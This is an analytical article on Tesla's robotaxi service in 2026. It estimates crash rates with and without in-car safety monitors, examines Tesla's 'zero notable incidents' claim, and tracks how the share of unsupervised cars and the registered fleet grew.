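All of these crashes happened while monitors were supervising the software. If a monitor pressed the stop button in time, there was no crash to report, so the reported rate counts only the times the software and the monitor both failed. Electrek argued in March that the software alone must be worse than this rate. That is probably right, but how much worse is unknown. The software alone would have crashed once every 29,000 miles if monitors prevented half of all crashes, and once every 5,700 miles if they prevented nine in ten.

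Tesla could have reduced the uncertainty about the cars' safety by publishing how often monitors stopped them and how many of those stops prevented a collision. Electrek noted in October 2025 that no such data was available.

The closest public substitute is data from Tesla owners. Another comment under *Tesla's Not-A-Robotaxi Service* quotes figures from FSD Tracker, where owners log their drives. In cities, version 14 of FSD averaged 869 miles between critical disengagements, in which the driver takes over to prevent something serious. The figure is relevant to Robotaxi because Elluswamy had called the customer and Robotaxi versions "mostly the same". However, it can overstate the danger, because the owners are volunteers and a nervous driver takes over in many situations that the software would have handled without a crash. At that rate, the first 380,000 miles without monitors would have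 included more than 430 critical failures, but Tesla reported fewer than ten crashes. Either most of the owners' interventions did not prevent crashes, or the Robotaxi software and the streets Tesla chose made a large difference.

The unsupervised cars also drove on a small set of streets, so the fleet's average might have overstated their risk. In January nobody outside Tesla could tell whether the easier streets offset the risk of removing the safety monitor. Tesla sensibly limited the potential damage by running only one or two cars, but it still exposed other road users, who had not agreed to take part, to a risk it had not publicly measured.

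### "Zero notable incidents"

Tesla made its main safety claim for the unsupervised cars on its 22 July 2026 earnings call, where Elluswamy told investors that the cars had driven more than 380,000 miles with "zero notable incidents", as Fox Business reported. The Standard's *Teslas once bullish tone on robotaxis shifts* put the whole service's total at 2.5 million paid miles, so about 15% were driven without a monitor.

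Tesla did not define "notable", but the word cannot mean "reported", because Motorhead counted three driverless crashes in federal data for each of May, June and July. That puts the total by the time of the call at between six and nine, or one crash per 42,000 to 63,000 miles, which is about the same as Electrek's estimate for the cars with monitors.

Elluswamy also said that any reports involved others hitting a stationary Tesla. The two June crashes that Alvarez described fit that statement. In Austin, an SUV changing lanes struck another car and then a robotaxi waiting at a red light. In Dallas, a vehicle reversed into a robotaxi parked in an alley. Neither robotaxi had a passenger, and nobody was hurt. But Motorhead's count for June is one higher than Alvarez's, and the extra crash may be an exception. The Houston crash, in which a remote operator was driving, may be another. Walford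 (2026) reported in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News* in July that Tesla had filed four more crash reports, one of them probably for that crash.

If "notable" meant a crash with an injury, the claim may well have been true, but it would not show that the cars were safer than human drivers. Live in the Future tested this with a human benchmark of 2.78 injury crashes per million miles, from the same Waymo study. Over 380,000 miles, an average human driver would be expected to have 0.38 × 2.78, or 1.06, injury crashes. The chance of having none is e^-1.06, or about 35%. Tesla would have needed about 1.08 million miles without an injury crash to show, at the usual 95% confidence level, that its cars had a lower injury-crash rate than the benchmark. The site is little known, but its arithmetic is correct. It also acknowledged that Tesla's cars drove on quieter streets than the benchmark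 assumes, so an average driver's chance of having no injury crashes there would have been higher than 35%.

### Crashes reported since July

The cars without monitors soon passed that distance. Motorhead put their total at nearly 2 million miles through September, with 24 crashes, compared with 19 for the cars with monitors since July 2025. The cars without monitors therefore crashed about once per 83,000 miles, with a 95% range of 56,000 to 130,000. That range overlaps heavily with the monitored fleet's range in January, so there is no clear sign that removing the monitors changed how often the cars crashed. The software, the cities and possibly the method of counting miles had also changed since January.

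Motorhead's own totals suggest that crashes grew more slowly than miles after the July call. The cars then drove about 1.6 million miles and had 15 to 18 crashes, or one per 90,000 to 108,000 miles, a lower rate than before the call. Motorhead argued the opposite, and stressed that driverless crashes jumped to nine in August and six in September. The improvement may be exaggerated, because the earlier total of 380,000 miles covered paid rides, while the later total of 2 million may include empty driving.

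Most of the crashes were slow, but Tesla did not avoid injuries altogether. Motorhead counted one driverless crash in September in which someone needed hospital treatment. It may be the one described in The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*, in which a robotaxi in Dallas drove over a pothole near a work zone at about 29 mph with two riders aboard, one of whom later said they had sought medical care. Taken literally, Musk's goal of no injuries had failed, though this was not really the kind of accident he was worried about.

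Reports conflict on whether a second driverless injury happened in Austin. In September, Tesla began using the Cybercab, a two-seat car with no steering wheel or pedals, for rides there. Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, wrote that four of the Cybercab's eight crashes involved driverless cars in Austin, and that a 5 mph crash there caused a minor injury that led to a hospital visit. But Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* reported that both injury crashes happened at high speed during tests with a driver aboard.

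The Austin police were more positive. Lieutenant William White confirmed that Tesla's robotaxis had had no major crashes or traffic citations in the city, according to Basenor's *Tesla Robotaxi Austin Safety Record*. His statement is consistent with the low speeds in the federal reports.

A crash count also misses dangerous driving that doesn't cause a crash. In October, federal regulators began evaluating a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed in active school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists three videos as supporting evidence and no crashes. The agency has not decided whether the petition has merit. If the allegation is true, the cars could have had a good crash record while regularly driving in a way that would eventually injure a child.

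### Tesla's own safety report

Tesla publishes a safety report for FSD, and Motorhead writes that the company promotes the software as having nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers. Tesla bases its human baseline on federal mileage figures and national crash samples. Critics dispute whether the Tesla and human figures include the same kinds of crashes. One article quoted under *Tesla's Not-A-Robotaxi Service* reports an allegation that Tesla counted its own crashes only if airbags or similar restraints deployed, but compared them with a national average that included minor crashes.

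The report measures how safe the software is when customers are supposed to watch the road and take over, so even a perfect comparison would not settle how safe the Austin cars would be without the supervisor Tesla was removing in January. Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) charts the paid miles its robotaxis had driven but gives no crash or injury figures for them.

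## Did the share of unsupervised cars rise as Elluswamy said?

The share rose, but unevenly. About 4% of the Austin cars had no monitor in January 2026, and by mid-August volunteers could not find a ride with a monitor. In between, the number of unsupervised cars stayed flat or fell for weeks at a time. Elluswamy had promised only that the ratio would "increase over time", which allows for slow progress. Musk's forecast that autonomy would increase dramatically "every month essentially" was wrong for much of the first half of the year.

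### The counts from January to June

More than a month after the launch, there was little sign of growth. Molla reported that Robotaxi Tracker had identified eight unsupervised cars in Austin, but that people had seen only one of them in the past week and had last seen the other seven about three weeks earlier. Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies took 15 robotaxi rides in Austin around that time, and two (13%) had no monitor. With so few rides, the true share could have been anywhere from 2% to 40%. On 16 March, Electrek also counted one unsupervised car, in a fleet of about 35.

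The number then grew quickly for about six weeks. Electrek put it at four to eight at the end of March, and three weeks later Axios reported about a dozen. Quartz reported a peak of 25 in late April and about 20 in early June. It also cited a presentation by Austin officials that put Tesla's whole fleet in the city at roughly 50.

| Date in 2026 | Cars without monitors | Austin fleet | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
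| 22 January | 2 | About 45 | 4% |
| 16 March | 1 | About 35 | 3% |
| 31 March | 4 to 8 | 37 to 42 | 10% to 22% |
| 21 April | About 12 | More than 40 | Under 30% |
| Late April | 25 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Early June | About 20 | About 50 | 40% |
| Mid-August | 54 | 54 seen | 100% |

The count doubled in late April, within days of Tesla's first-quarter results on 22 April. Tesla may have wanted to show investors progress, as Axios's transportation correspondent suspected of the Dallas and Houston launches that week. Volunteers may also have been late to record cars that had been running for a while.

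The number of unsupervised cars may not have fallen from 25 to 20. Quartz called the 25 a "cumulative high", and a cumulative count can't go down, so the 20 probably comes from a different measure, such as cars seen recently. If the late-April fleet had 40 to 50 cars and all 25 were still in use, at least half the fleet was already unsupervised, and the share had fallen to 40% by June.

Musk had tied any big expansion to version 15 of FSD, a rebuild of the software. Quartz took this to mean that the fleet would not grow much until late 2026 or early 2027. Tesla removed the remaining Austin monitors well before then.

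### Why the share and the number can disagree

The counts of unsupervised cars published in the spring were confusing largely because they covered different periods. Molla reported one unsupervised car in the past week and eight since January. Jalopnik, in an undated article that seems to be from about the same time, reported four in the past 30 days. Jalopnik put the fleet at 37 cars, so the unsupervised share could be 3% (past week), 11% (past 30 days) or 22% (since January). Electrek's range of four to eight matches the counts for the two longer periods and may come from the same data.

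Jalopnik concluded that Tesla appeared to have cut the unsupervised fleet from eight cars to four. That is possible, but a car nobody has photographed for a month could also be parked, in use with a monitor aboard, or missed by observers. The weekly count is the best guide to a rider's chances of getting an unsupervised car, while the cumulative count better shows how many cars Tesla had ever let carry a customer without an employee inside.

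The fleet also seems to have shrunk, from about 45 cars in January to about 35 in mid-March. That alone would have raised the share of two unsupervised cars from 4.4% to 5.7%.

### When the monitors left Austin

The clearest evidence that Tesla had stopped mixing monitored and unmonitored cars in Austin came in August from Ethan McKanna, who runs Robotaxi Tracker. He told The Verge that the tracker had logged 170 Austin rides in 54 cars over the previous two weeks, all without a monitor. The Next Web quoted him as saying that Austin had "seemingly stopped supervised rides for a couple weeks now". *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) covered the change on 20 August, so the last monitored rides probably took place in the first week of August or earlier.

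A run of 170 logged rides without a monitor is fairly strong evidence that few Austin rides still had one. If 5% had, the chance of seeing no monitored rides in 170 would have been about one in 6,000. Even at 2%, it would have been about 3%. These figures assume that riders were equally likely to log both kinds of ride. Fans might have been more eager to report a car with empty front seats, but most of the tracker's data came from people whose rides were logged automatically, which reduces the problem.

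Tesla does not seem to have announced the change. McKanna was not a fully independent witness because of his internship at Tesla, but riders on Reddit and X described the same thing, and The Verge thought the shift was real. Bonk's headline said only that it "might" have happened.

Tesla's July report to shareholders does not establish the date either. *Tesla Robotaxi passes 2.4 million paid miles* (Juurikas, 2026) reports that unsupervised rides were by then live in Austin and five other metropolitan areas. But Austin had offered some unsupervised rides since January, so its inclusion does not show whether other cars there still had monitors.

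Tesla seems to have reached 100% mostly by taking monitors out of cars it already had. The share of unsupervised cars more than doubled in about two months, while the Austin fleet hardly grew. The fleet had about 50 cars in June, and riders used 54 in August, some of which had carried monitors before.

Electrek's launch-day test was whether most cars would still have monitors six months later, on 22 July. In the last count before that date, about 60% of the cars had monitors, and the two weeks that McKanna described began in early August. Tesla therefore probably failed the test by a few weeks, but the tracker's records were out of date, so the monitors could have left earlier.

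### Why one report had 17 cars and another 54

The Next Web reported the 54 cars, but also wrote that the Austin fleet had reportedly shrunk from about 25 cars in the spring to about 17. The 25 matches the late-April peak reported by Quartz, which covered only cars without monitors. The 17 probably covers only those cars too, which would mean that it excludes every car the volunteers still listed as supervised.

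Those records were out of date. A week before McKanna's announcement, the tracker showed 28 active unsupervised cars across six markets in Texas and Florida. When McKanna updated the tracker's data, he found nearly twice that number in Austin alone. Part of the increase came from Tesla removing monitors and part from better counting. Nobody has determined how much each contributed, so the decline observers thought they saw earlier in the summer may never have happened.

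The 54 is a count of different cars over two weeks, so fewer may have been out at any one time, but it is probably close to the size of the working fleet. If each ride were assigned a car at random, 170 rides in a fleet of 57 would use about 54 different cars on average. Some cars give more rides than others, and a rider who orders several trips may get the same car repeatedly, so the fleet was probably somewhat larger than 57. It can't have been 17 unless Tesla was replacing cars every few days.

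### Did Tesla mix the fleet in other cities?

Tesla used this arrangement only in Austin. It opened with no monitors in the cars in Dallas and Houston on 18 April, in Miami on 3 July, and in Orlando and Tampa on 21 July. In the San Francisco Bay Area, where Tesla operates under a different kind of permit, every car still had a safety driver.

The Next Web wrote that Tesla "dropped the safety monitor in Miami in July", which could suggest that Miami had monitors at first. If it did, it must have had them only briefly, since Tesla opened there on 3 July and Juurikas listed the city as unsupervised on 22 July. The same list included Orlando and Tampa, which had opened the day before.

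In October 2025, Musk planned to start each new city with about three months of monitored rides. In Dallas and Houston, Tesla instead limited the risk by starting very small. Axios reported that Houston had two cars in about 24 square miles of suburbs northwest of the centre, and that the Dallas service area was about the same size but included downtown. By early June, according to Quartz, Dallas had three cars and Houston had six.

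The share of unsupervised cars was 100% in Houston, with two cars on the road, and under 30% in Austin, with about a dozen. Elluswamy's ratio measures how far Tesla had stopped using monitors in a city, but a rider there would also need to know how many cars were running.

Tesla also opened new cities later than it had planned. Electrek's March article lists seven targets for the first half of 2026: Dallas, Houston, Phoenix, Miami, Orlando, Tampa and Las Vegas. Tesla opened two of them by the end of June and three more in July. Juurikas reported that Tesla was preparing to open in Phoenix and Las Vegas, but The Next Web wrote that Nevada had approved only 10 of the 5,000 cars Tesla asked for.

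Growth picked up in the cities that were open. McKanna counted roughly 30 driverless Teslas in Dallas and Houston in one week of August, up from nine in early June. Tesla added Fort Worth and San Antonio in November, again without monitors.

### The Cybercab and the Texas register

The Cybercab began carrying passengers in Austin on 3 September. The Texas Tribune reported that Musk had sent dozens of them onto the streets, and cited Robotaxi Tracker's count of more than 200 unsupervised Teslas across the six cities in Texas and Florida. A mixed fleet is much less practical with the Cybercab, because a monitor would take one of its two seats and have no controls.

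From then on, news reports increasingly measured Tesla's growth by the number of automated vehicles it had registered in Texas. Tesla had 42 registered at the end of May. *Tesla's active robotaxi fleet in Austin crashes back to 8 vehicles* (Lambert, 2026) reported 476 on 22 September, including 285 added in the previous 30 days. Musk had once told investors that Austin alone would have 500 robotaxis by the end of 2025, but nearly nine months after that date Tesla still had fewer than 500 registered in all of Texas.

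Tesla then registered cars in large batches. On the afternoon of 17 November it added 200 Cybercabs and one Model Y, bringing its total to 1,507, according to *单日新增200辆，Cybercab在特斯拉得州Robotaxi车队占比超一半* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家. That put Tesla ahead of Waymo, which had 1,321. By 4 December the register listed 1,224 Cybercabs and 734 Model Ys, for a total of 1,958 Teslas.

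A registered car is one that Tesla has entered in the state's records for automated vehicles. IT之家 pointed out that the record does not show where the car will operate or whether it has carried anyone. A video from mid-November showed more than 50 Cybercabs in a Dallas parking lot, when the public could ride in them only in Austin. The register therefore can't be used to count working cars, and it doesn't cover the whole fleet because it leaves out Tesla's cars in Florida.

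Riders' reports give some idea of the gap. Hale (2026), in *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas*, reported in late November that riders had logged 518 of the 1,107 registered Cybercabs, or 47%. This makes the gap look slightly larger than it was, because Tesla had registered 285 of the cars in one day that week and riders had hardly had time to find them. Without that batch, riders had logged up to 63%. But the 518 also includes any car that riders logged in September and have not seen since.

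### Were only eight cars working in September?

Lambert, Electrek's editor in chief, made the most pessimistic comparison. Of the 476 Teslas registered in Texas on 22 September, volunteers had matched 265 to number plates seen on the road and seen 179 in the previous 30 days. In the previous week, they had logged only eight carrying passengers in Austin. Lambert wrote that this was about the same number as when the service opened in June 2025, and that Tesla had "no net growth" in 15 months.

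The figure of eight cars covers only Austin, while the 476 covers all of Texas, so comparing them is unfair. The weekly count also depends on how many people are logging rides. It went above 100 in early September, when Tesla had invited supporters and influencers to Austin to try the Cybercab, and collapsed after they left. Lambert saw the surge as a publicity effort that Tesla did not sustain. But if the visitors were doing much of the logging, the count would have dropped sharply even with every car still running.

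Tesla's mileage suggests that this is at least part of the explanation. Fox Business reported 380,000 unsupervised miles on 22 July, and Dow (2026), in *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*, reported 1 million on 3 September. The total was nearly 2 million by the end of September, according to 苏 (2026), in *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华*, an article on Tesla's third-quarter results. If Tesla counted these miles the same way each time, the daily average rose from about 2,100 in the first six months to 14,400 in the next six weeks, and then about 37,000 for the rest of September.

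Those miles cover six cities, so they do not directly show how many cars were working in Austin. But if Austin accounted for only a sixth of the miles driven in September after the Cybercab launch, or about 6,200 a day, eight cars would each have had to drive about 770 miles a day, averaging 32 miles an hour around the clock. Austin's share was probably higher. According to IT之家's summary of Tesla's first robotaxi safety report, Austin had the most unsupervised miles of any city between 22 January and 18 October, followed by Dallas with 608,130.

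By October Tesla clearly had far more than eight cars operating in Austin. Lambert (2026), in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*, reported that Tesla's robotaxis drove more miles there than Waymo's in one week. Waymo had about 300 cars in the city in June. If it still had that many, and each company's cars drove about the same distance a day, Tesla would have needed around 300 too. Nationwide, Waymo still drove seven times as many miles a week as Tesla.

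Tesla's most recent total is harder to interpret. On 2 December it announced that its Model Y and Cybercab robotaxis had driven more than 10 million "autonomous miles". Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, noted that the total might include supervised rides, or testing from before the paid service began. If all of it was unsupervised, Tesla drove about 8 million unsupervised miles in nine weeks, or 127,000 a day, more than three times its September pace. But the robotaxis had already driven roughly 2 million paid miles with an employee aboard by July. If Tesla included those, the pace since September would be at most about 95,000 miles a day, still well over double the September pace.
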